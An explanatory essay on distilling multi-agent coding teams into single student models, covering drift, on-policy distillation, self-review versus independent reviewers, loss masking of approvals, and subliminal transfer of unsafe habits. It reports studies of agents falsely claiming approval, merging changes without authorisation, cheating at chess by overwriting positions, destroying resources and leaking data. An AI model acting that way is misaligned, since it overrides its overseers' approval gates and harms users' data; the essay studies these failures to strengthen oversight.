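After the imitation stage, Li and colleagues trained their students further by reinforcement learning. For web research, they first removed questions that a large model could answer without tools in more than 30% of 32 attempts. The student then tried each remaining question several times. A second model compared each final answer with the correct one, and the reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In mathematics and programming, the reward required both a correct answer and correctly formatted tool calls. The reward did not otherwise depend on how the student reached the answer.

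The table compares a 32-billion-parameter student with the OAgents multi-agent system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

| Test | OAgents team | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 58.3% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| BrowseComp | 13.7% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.2% | 16.3% | 18.0% |

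These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the gaps between student and teacher are still informative. The GAIA test had 103 questions, so the final gap there is three questions. On the ten GAIA questions with reported token counts, the student used 84.6% fewer tokens than the team.

Imitating the team produced most of the student's ability in web research, but reinforcement learning contributed more than two-fifths of its improvement in mathematics. The average score across five mathematics tests rose from 36.6% for the original model to 60.0% after imitation and 78.0% after reinforcement learning. The student no longer copies the team during reinforcement learning, so filtering the team's runs does not directly control what it learns in that stage.

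Researchers had trained single models on exchanges between several agents before *AgentArk*. *MAGDi* (2024), for example, recorded the interactions as graphs and distilled them into smaller models. *AgentArk* compares three ways of distilling debates among five agents. In each round, every agent read what the others had written in the previous round, then wrote out its own reasoning. The debate ended when the agents agreed or ran out of rounds. Luo and colleagues then used each method to train student models on the correct and self-corrected reasoning.

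In the simplest method, the student imitated the reasoning followed by the answer. In the second, a strong model extracted up to three different correct lines of reasoning from each debate, and the student imitated all of them. The third method trained a separate model to judge individual steps. The student then wrote several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning favoured those that the judge scored above the group's average. A pilot study had found that training on final answers alone made students fit the particular task and generalise poorly. This counts against the original form of iterated amplification, in which the student saw only questions and answers.

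The average gain of 4.8% combines average gains of 4–6% on test problems of the same kind as the training problems with 1–3% on other kinds. The students also appeared to check their work more. Another language model scored their solutions for verification of intermediate steps, and the average rose from 2.41 for the untrained model to 4.07 with the third method. If checking weakens outside the training domain as much as accuracy gains do, a student could check its work carefully in testing but less carefully in deployment. Nobody measured this, so it is only a reason to test whether checking holds up outside the training domain.

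Two limits weaken *AgentArk* as evidence about safe agents. It tested reasoning without tools, so its students had no chance to take or refrain from a harmful action. Its "robustness" result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Luo and colleagues scored the answers by how many words and phrases they shared with reference answers. One such score rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but an answer that leaves out "not" can share nearly all its words with the reference and still contradict it. The test also doesn't measure how a student treats a refusal or an approval gate. *Chain-of-Agents* used tools, but its tests also scored only final answers and solutions.

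### Leaving the recorded path

A student that imitates recorded runs learns what to do in the states that occurred in those runs, where a state includes everything in the context and the condition of the files. When the student is deployed, its own actions produce the next state. If it does something slightly odd, the next state is also slightly odd, and its training covers that state less well, so it may then do something odder. This is usually called drift.

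Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad drift can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run. Let ε be the average chance, at each step, that the student does something other than what the teacher would have done, measured in states from the teacher's own runs. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + ε · T²

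The chance that the student departs from the teacher at least once is at most ε · T. In the worst case, one departure spoils the whole run, which adds at most T to the total loss. Multiplying the two gives ε · T².

Take an error rate of 0.1% per step and a run of 200 steps, which is not long for a coding agent. If the errors are independent, the chance of leaving the recorded path at least once is

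1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If the student never returns to the path after leaving it, it spends an average of about 19 steps of a 200-step run off the path. In a 400-step run the average is about 71, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the path. Ross and Bagnell's upper bound is higher, at 40 steps for the shorter run and 160 for the longer one.

In the maintenance team, the reviewer has a fair chance of catching an error by the coder. If the team had the same error rate and the other agents immediately caught nine out of ten errors, the chance that an error goes uncorrected would be about 2% instead of 18%. A student that works alone in one context has no other agent to correct it. The logs can also be misleading. They show the coder recovering from its mistakes, but it often recovered because a reviewer had told it what was wrong.

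The 18% includes harmless departures from the log, such as choosing a different name for a variable. Language models are also trained on much more than these logs and can often cope with a state that none of the logs contains. Li and colleagues found that a student trained only with a Python interpreter could search the web correctly when its instructions described the search tool. However, a student trained only on web research usually failed with the Python interpreter because it formatted the calls incorrectly.

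A student trained without any examples of deploying a change may still deploy one correctly on its first attempt if it has the credentials and a description of the command. For safety, this is more worrying than a failed attempt, because a developer might assume the student can't deploy at all.

### Feedback on the student's own runs

The remedy for drift is to let the student act and have the teacher correct it in the states it reaches. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published such a method, DAgger, in 2011. The student does a run, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and these corrections join the training data for the next round. If the student needs at most u steps to recover from an error, errors now add roughly u · ε · T steps to a run of T steps, where ε is the error rate in the states the student visits. With 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and recovery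 within 5 steps, errors add about one step, compared with a bound of 40 for offline imitation.

For language models this is on-policy distillation. In the form that the survey by Luo and colleagues gives, the loss is

L_on(θ) = E[ D(p_θ(· | h), p_teacher(· | h)) ]

Here h is the history that the student has produced so far in its own run, and E is the average over such histories. The two p's are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible continuation, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

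The choice of D affects safety. Suppose that in some state the teacher carries on 90% of the time, asks a person 10% of the time, and bypasses a restriction one time in ten thousand. Student A never asks. Student B asks as often as the teacher but bypasses the restriction 5% of the time. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, penalises a student for doing what the teacher avoids, and gives A a penalty of 0.11 and B a penalty of 0.26. The forward version penalises a student for leaving out what the teacher does, and gives A an infinite penalty and B a penalty of 0.05. A developer should therefore be wary of using the reverse measure alone when trying to preserve a rare habit of asking, and of using the forward measure alone when the main concern is forbidden actions. In practice, training works on tokens rather than whole actions, so the effect is less clean.

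The method is harder to apply to agents that use tools. The survey describes a student that leaves out part of a search command and receives an error message. The teacher can read the message and show the student the corrected command, which a log of successful searches would never have contained. But as errors accumulate, the teacher also faces unfamiliar situations, and its token-by-token advice becomes less reliable. SOD, one of the methods in the survey, therefore gives the advice less weight when the gap between student and teacher grows from one step to the next. This makes sense if the aim is to finish the task, but it also means that the student gets the least guidance when it has strayed furthest. At that point, a warning to stop might still be good advice even if the teacher's next search command is not.

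FutureBridge-OPD has the teacher take over for a few steps and then checks whether the student can continue successfully. TurnOPD treats an action and the tool's reply as one unit, because a student can write a correct command and then ignore the reply. New methods are appearing quickly. *ECOD* (2026), another such method for agents that take many turns, cites at least four more for agents.

Training a student on its own runs alone is not enough. In *AgentArk*, Luo and colleagues compared their third method with one in which the student improved on its own solutions without a debate. On school mathematics problems, the debate-trained student gained 1.62% and the self-trained student gained 0.99%. The reinforcement learning in *Chain-of-Agents* also uses the student's own runs, so it can teach the student to recover from its own errors. But the reward is based on the final answer, so a student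 that recovers by getting around a restriction receives the same reward as one that recovers by permitted means.

Collecting on-policy runs is risky because a half-trained student makes mistakes with real commands before anyone knows how it behaves, whereas in offline training it is only trained on recorded mistakes. The maintenance student should do its on-policy training in a copy of the program that cannot affect customers. The developer therefore needs a good harness for training, even if they plan to do without one later.

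The remaining difficulty is that the teacher is a team. A single teacher model can read the student's history and give a probability for every next token, but the maintenance team has no single set of probabilities, and none of its members ever had a context like the student's. The developer could hand the student's half-finished work to the whole team and record what happens. This shows most faithfully what the team would do, but it takes the most compute. Asking only the reviewer for a critique takes less compute, but the student can't imitate a critique directly, so the developer has to turn it into a correction or a preference between two attempts.

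The same model can also serve as both teacher and student, with the teacher given information that the student won't have. The survey reports several methods that do this with hints from later in the run. In the maintenance example, the teacher could be the student's own model after it has read the reviewer's objection about customers' names. The student would then learn to write a wrapper that never copies the names. This would improve the code, and it might be the best use of a reviewer's work. But the training text would contain no objection or correction, so a person reading the student's later runs would see a clean change and couldn't tell whether the student had considered the customers' names.

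## Whether a model checking itself replaces a separate reviewer

If the developer trains the student on the reviewer's words as well as the coder's, the student's runs will include an objection about customers' names, a correction and an approval, but the student will have written all three. Whether this self-review catches as much as the separate reviewer did depends on what made that reviewer useful.

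A separate reviewer starts with an empty context. Suppose the coder wrongly concludes early on that no customer uses an old feature. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that conclusion, while the reviewer sees only a change that removes a feature. The harness also tells the coder to finish the job and the reviewer to look for faults. Finally, the coder cannot approve its own change by writing "approved", because the harness accepts that word only from another process.

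### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose, for illustration, that the coder makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes. Then 0.2% of tasks (2% × 10%) end with a serious mistake in the program. If the student makes mistakes as often as the coder but misses 60% of them when it reviews its own work, the figure rises to 1.2%. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 12 serious mistakes instead of 2, even though the student's logs contain a review of every change.

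The miss rate that matters is the one on this particular coder's mistakes, which may be much higher than on mistakes in general. Say the coder and the reviewer run on the same model, and 30% of the coder's mistakes come from gaps that both share. The reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%

The final error rate is now 0.74%, so the shared gaps have eliminated more than half of the reviewer's advantage over self-review. Adding a second reviewer with the same weights lowers the rate only to 0.61%, whereas two fully independent reviewers would lower it to 0.02%.

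The coder's error rate may also change when another agent checks its work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams sometimes do less checking themselves, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. But in the first example, the coder would have to err in 12% of tasks, six times as often, before the team did as badly as the student.

### Reviewing in the same context and in a fresh one

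*Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which agents prepared and published records from 2,452 water-monitoring stations in Florida. One agent used the wrong coordinate fields and produced map files that were valid in format but put the stations in the wrong places. An audit caught the error before publication. Overall, the agent that produced the data missed all four errors in its own output, and the same model working as an auditor caught them all.

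Four cases show very little. If the producer and the auditor had been equally likely to be the one to catch each error, the auditor would still have caught all four one time in sixteen. The count also favours the auditor, because it leaves out errors the producer fixed before the audit and may leave out errors that both missed. The auditor also had instructions about what to check at that point, so we can't tell whether the fresh context or the better instructions helped it catch the errors.

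Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, models wrote patches for software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave each rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new context where a user's message contained the patch. Tests then showed which patches worked. AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one, was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. The models mainly overrated their broken patches.

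In another of the study's settings, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch had little effect, as did letting it reason at greater length. The bias depended on the patch appearing in the model's own part of the conversation. This condition holds when a student plays coder and reviewer in one context, but not when the harness runs it in several contexts.

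The bias is also easy to miss. When a model rated another model's patches in the self-review format, AUROC went back up to 0.99, so a developer who tests the student's self-review on a fixed set of examples might find nothing wrong with it. However, Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and did not study long runs with many turns.

Other evidence gives less support to reviewing in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then asked the same model to find them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, not a significant difference. The original-session reviews found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms.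 A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session. The study is small, and Song had to exclude one run because its records might not have been genuine model output.

The two studies may not conflict. Song asked for a list of faults, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or a verdict. A model might find faults in its own work about as well as in anyone else's and still be too ready to approve it. That would be a problem for an approval gate, which relies on the verdict.

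Training can probably make a model better at catching its own errors. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), 14 open models without special training in reasoning were given the same error either in a user's message or in their own unfinished answer. Moving the error into the model's own answer cut the rate of correct final answers by an average of 64.5%. Tsui traced this to training data in which people rarely correct themselves. Training one model on just 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76% of the gap. The logs of a team with a good reviewer contain many corrections, so distillation could have a similar effect. The higher scores for checking in *AgentArk* are consistent with this.

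### Who writes the approval

A student that reviews its own work more honestly can still approve that work without anyone else's agreement. Whether it learns to review more honestly depends largely on the loss mask.

A merged training text might end with the coder finishing its change and handing over to the reviewer. A label marks the start of the reviewer's turn, the reviewer writes "approved", another label returns the turn to the coder, and the coder asks the harness to deploy.

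If the reviewer's part has a mask of 1, training makes each of its tokens more likely in that position. When the student later works alone and reaches the handover, the most likely continuation is the reviewer's label followed by a review, so the student writes both and then requests deployment. Keeping only successful runs makes this worse, because every review in the remaining texts ends in approval.

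If the reviewer's part has a loss mask of 0, the student learns to write the handover and respond to a review, but gets no practice in writing one. Somebody then has to supply a real review before the run can continue. The token that ends the coder's turn needs a mask of 1, or the student may not learn to stop. The harness also has to cut off the output at that token, because a language model can continue almost any text and could write the review itself, even without practice.

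The usual rule of masking tool results doesn't settle which mask to choose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, states the rule more broadly, as training only on tokens that the model itself produced. If a developer breaks this rule, the loss still falls smoothly, so they get no warning that the model is learning to invent tool results. The rule is ambiguous for a team of agents because the reviewer is also a model and often has the same weights as the coder.

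*FaithEyes* (2026) offers a sensible way to train one model as both worker and judge. A main agent writes code to process images, and a subagent running on the same model judges whether the processed image helps. In the main agent's training texts, the judgement has a loss mask of 0, like a tool result. The judge's own work goes into separate texts with separate instructions. The model therefore learns both jobs but is never trained to write a judgement in the middle of the main agent's work. A maintenance student that the harness runs in several contexts could learn its two roles in the same way.

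Correct masking doesn't guarantee that the student will wait for approval. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a small customer-service agent trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that checked only the final state of a shop's database. When the experimenters hid the user's "yes" from the agent before training, it asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. Asking again never raised the agent's score during training.

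Agents in real use have also claimed approval that nobody gave. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), a researcher answered an agent's suggestion with "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once, although an oversight agent's order to stand down was still in force. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites a report of coding agents that merged pull requests without authorisation and falsely claimed approvals. A harness can prevent a student from acting on a false claim of approval if it accepts approval only from the reviewer's process or a person's account, regardless of what the student writes.

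### An action mistaken for evidence

A student that writes its own approval may also become more confident in its change. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

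As a predictor, the model works well. It gives each box a 50% chance, and once it reads that the expert opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random, and its own choice enters the text just as the expert's did. So it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize | the model opened box 1) = 1/2

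The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns only from their effects and doesn't take the actions themselves as evidence about facts that came before them. In a simulation with five slot machines, a model that treated its actions as evidence tended to repeat its early choices and often settled on the wrong machine. A model that treated them as interventions kept exploring and found the best one.

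In the maintenance logs, "approved" is good evidence because a reviewer wrote it after examining the change. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of being sound, and the reviewer passes every sound change and 10% of the bad ones. A real approval raises the chance to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%. If the student writes the approval itself, the chance is still 60%, but the student may act as if it were 94% and might skip a final test it would otherwise have run. The student is right to rely on an approval that has a mask of 0 and comes from a real reviewer, because that approval is an observation.

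Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the delusion arises only when the expert relied on a fact the model can't see. If the student's context contains everything the reviewer relied on, a careful self-review can be as well founded as the original review. The danger is greater with the person at the approval gate, who may know things that aren't in any log of the agents' messages, such as that a big customer is in the middle of an audit and nothing should change this week.

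More recorded runs don't remove the problem, because the hidden fact is missing from all of them. An expert who knows the fact can help by correcting the model in the situations its own choices create. This approach resembles DAgger and is another reason to prefer on-policy training for a student that has to make such decisions.

### Copies with the same blind spots

The comparison so far is based on a team whose reviewer was independent of the coder. If the reviewer was a copy of the coder, it was only partly independent to begin with, so distillation removes less independence.

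*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each verifier saw only a problem and a proposed answer, so it had a fresh context even when the answer was its own. Models still gained least from verifying their own answers and most from verifying those of other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own, and reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The type of task also mattered, because checking a sudoku is easier than solving it, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A reviewer that doesn't know how the new library behaves therefore can't catch a mistake the coder made for the same reason.

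Tsui also looked at errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For those models, a review in a fresh context would have caught about one in ten of these errors at best.

Adding more copies helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on estimation questions and found a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model, against 0.591 between different models. With correlation ρ, n answers are worth

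n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so 30 answers from one model count for about 1.1. Different models are better but far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the highest correlations among accurate models and models from the same developer. None of these studies measured code review, where a reviewer can run the program and doesn't have to rely on what it knows.

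The closest evidence for code comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a follow-up to Song's experiment. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one of those reviews plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so the 10% in the first example was optimistic.

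Distilling a team made of copies of one model may lose less error detection than you would expect from the team's structure. The loss is greater if the reviewer was a different model, or if the student reviews its code in the same context where it wrote the code.

### A model that learned to check its own work

The best case for self-review comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then used reinforcement learning to make the assessment honest. A proof received a score R_Y of 0, 0.5 or 1 from the verifier, and the self-assessment received a score R_Z for predicting that mark and describing the flaws accurately. For output in the right format, the reward was

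R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

A flawed proof that the model calls perfect gets a reward of 0, the same proof with an honest account of its flaws gets 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. After training, its self-assigned scores were good enough to pick out its better proofs, and repeated self-review improved the proofs.

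This shows that one model can learn to check itself in the same context in which it works. However, a separate verifier, first trained on marks from human experts, scored every self-assessment during training. Independent review was still necessary, but much of it took place before deployment. The method will work for software only to the extent that someone can build a verifier that judges reviews as reliably as this one judged proofs. Rewarding the student for finished changes that pass the tests would not be enough, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the review was honest.

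For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the model generate 64 candidate proofs and 64 separate analyses of each. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The model used the same weights to write and judge the proofs, but in separate calls.

Keeping a separate reviewer also takes relatively little compute. Song estimates that a fresh review session handles about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work typically runs to more than 50,000. A developer can train the student to check itself, which removes some errors early, and still run a second process to review its output.

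## Which habits pass from the teacher to the student

A developer can deliberately teach a student model to check its own work. The student also picks up habits that nobody meant to teach, and some of these appear nowhere in its training text.

### Habits that the training text doesn't show

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every output that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

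Whether a habit passes to the student depends a great deal on the starting model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

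A simplified version takes two lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

s = η JᵀJd

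where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the two models had started from different weights, Jd would no longer describe the difference between their outputs and the argument would fail. The result also covers only one small step, and d contains everything that changed in the teacher. It doesn't guarantee that a particular habit will pass.

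The effect is often fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a context. One student that had inherited a preference for wolves named them 50.4% of the time under the prompt it had trained with, but 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt. Llama 3.1 models showed no effect. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

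More complicated habits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess test that an agent can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game, and had the altered teacher write number sequences. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers.

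These chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. When a student was trained on the teacher's token probabilities for unrelated text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the text alone explained none.

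### A teacher with a preference for deleting things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an unsafe habit can pass through an agent's trajectories. They trained a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks like reading files and recording test results. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "delet", "purg" and "clean". They trained a student with the same base model on the remaining plans.

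The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. The student could delete something, or it could archive, suspend, back up or flag for review. Dang and colleagues trained three students, each with a different random seed, and ran each one five times on every task. In these 1,500 trials, the student's first substantive action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

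Only part of that gap came from the teacher's preference. Dang and colleagues also trained a student on the plans of a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks. They trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. They called this teacher's student the format-matched control. Both control students deleted more than the original model. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote terse plans, and students that copied this style committed to an action without investigating first.

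Dang and colleagues therefore built a second test in which tool calls took effect, looking things up carried no penalty, and the agent had up to eight turns.

| Model | Single turn: first action destructive | Multi-turn: first action destructive | Multi-turn: episode ends in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
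| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of teacher biased towards deletion | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls now mostly stayed close to the original model, but the biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed at least one resource in a third of its episodes. Compared with the format-matched control, the bias added about 23 percentage points to that rate.

Individual students varied widely around the averages. In the single-turn test, the three students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. In all five teacher-student pairings, including one from Llama to Qwen, the average was above the student's baseline, but 3 of the 15 individual students were not. A developer who trains one student and finds it harmless therefore learns little about what another run on the same data would produce.

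### What carried the preference

Having a language model audit the remaining plans did not help. The model caught all five destructive examples that Dang and colleagues had planted, even though none contained a filtered word. In the real data it found only one more plan to remove, and the average rate among new students was 41.8%, higher than before. One student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that single plan was removed, which shows how unstable the training was.

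The filtering itself may have passed information to the student. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the three teachers' plans, and the more it removed, the more destructive the student became. If a teacher mentions deletion whenever a task involves old data, for example, the filter removes every such task, and the student never sees an agent handle old data carefully. Each remaining plan is harmless, so an auditor who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

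But a strongly biased teacher mentions deletion more often, so the strength of its bias could explain both the heavy filtering and the destructive student. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed to the student. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it. The tools named in the remaining plans were slightly less consequential than those in the format-matched plans, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious.

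It's also unclear whether this was subliminal learning in Cloud's sense. The transfer worked in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect, and to some extent between model families. But the students trained with LoRA, so it's unknown whether training all the weights would have prevented the transfer.

### Where the preference stopped

The evidence from real command-line work is weak. Dang and colleagues tested a different habit, giving every user full permission to a file, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks for agents in a real shell. The student's first permission change was of this kind in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, and the original model's never was. They ran this evaluation once and do not rely on it.

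The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, and the training mainly changed what they did when no rule applied. When the prompt forbade destruction, for instance because an account was under a legal hold, all but one of the students destroyed something in 0–3% of trials, and the other did so in 14.1%. The students also scored about as well as the original model on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

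A habit tied to a trigger did not pass to the students in this study. One teacher learned to destroy things only when a certain phrase was present, but the phrase had no effect on its students. Dang and colleagues suspect that they had trained this teacher too weakly. Dubiński and colleagues partly transferred a triggered habit from a teacher that answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. A developer therefore can't assume that a habit with a trigger won't pass to the student.

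For the maintenance team, the result suggests that a student may respect "do not touch the customer database" and still be too quick to delete a log file that nobody mentioned. But the teacher was a single agent, and its plans included no reviewer or approval. A team's log might dilute one member's bad habit, because the other members write most of the text. If all the members are copies of one model, though, the habit might appear throughout the log. A reviewer that rejects destructive changes could act as another filter, with the same side effects. No published experiment seems to have distilled a team with oversight and measured any of these effects.

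### Cutting the harmful steps out of a run

Dang's filter discarded whole plans. A developer with long, expensive trajectories would prefer to cut only the bad steps, and Dixit (2026) tried this in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 agent runs, some with harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these runs and another copy on the same runs after Gemini had removed the harmful steps. Dixit then tested the models in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

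The original model leaked in 4.6% of trials. Training on the full runs raised this to 24.9%, and training on the cleaned runs to 24.6%, so the cleaning made almost no difference. Training on runs that Gemini had written as harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. The cause of the roughly nine-point gap between the cleaned and harmless runs was spread through the rest of the run, perhaps in the choice or order of the tools.

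Dixit's result suggests that masking only the mistaken commands may not be enough, because the student still trains on everything else the same agent wrote. This applies less to honest mistakes, since Dixit's teacher was instructed to misbehave. The leak test also used only one prompt, and other tests for scheming found none in any of the models.

The leak rate also depended on which model wrote the harmless runs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them for the same tasks, the student leaked 11.0% of the time instead of 15.5%. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts after every kind of training, including training on a public tool-use dataset, so they could not have been used to identify the worst student.

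### Losing refusals by learning to act

Training on harmless agent data can weaken a model's safety even without a biased teacher. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on ordinary programming demonstrations and, separately, three of the five on web browsing. They then gave the models harmful tasks. After training on web browsing, Llama-3.1-8B completed 61.9% of them, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

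Part of this increase comes from the models becoming more capable. The same Llama model completed only 2.4% of harmless web tasks before training and 22.4% afterwards, and an agent has to be able to use a web page to misuse it. Qwen2.5-7B completed four times as many harmful web tasks after training even though it refused more of them, 12.7% instead of 3.2%. On programming tasks, however, refusals fell in all five models, including from 19.9% to 3.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

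Hahm and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to the first few words of the reply. Before training on agent demonstrations, the Llama model began every refusal on the web test with "I cannot". The demonstrations begin with an action, so training makes the model more likely to start work. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones as before. Better opening phrases, found by search, raised refusals on web tasks by 68.3% on average and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. This fix is part of the harness, the software around the model, which supplies the phrase.

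The maintenance logs would probably have the same effect, because nearly every request in them is legitimate and the coder nearly always starts work. A filter for finished changes then removes the few refusals.

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) restored refusals that harmful fine-tuning had removed. They used the original model as the teacher for harmful requests and the fine-tuned model as the teacher for ordinary work. In one test, a Llama 2 model answered 61.9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on database queries mixed with harmful examples. Their method reduced this to 20.1%, close to the original 18.6%, with no loss of skill at writing queries. The developer of a maintenance student could likewise keep the model from before agent training as a second teacher, although Guo and colleagues tested written answers rather than actions.

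### Passing on caution

Good habits can pass as well. Besides the teacher that preferred deletion, Dang and colleagues trained students on plans from the teacher that preferred reversible actions. On tasks where deletion was the correct answer, these students chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model, so they applied the habit even where it was wrong. The filter had not removed reversible actions from the plans, so the students may have learned the habit by ordinary imitation.

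*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a good habit survives further training. The teacher had learned safety during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Its developers had rewritten dangerous web pages as safe explanations, refusals or lessons. The student was a standard model of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. One version learned from the teacher by offline distillation and another by on-policy distillation. Both also received ordinary safety training.

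Shang and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, then trained it further on school mathematics and measured again.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student, offline distillation | 0.31% | 15.47% |
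| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% |

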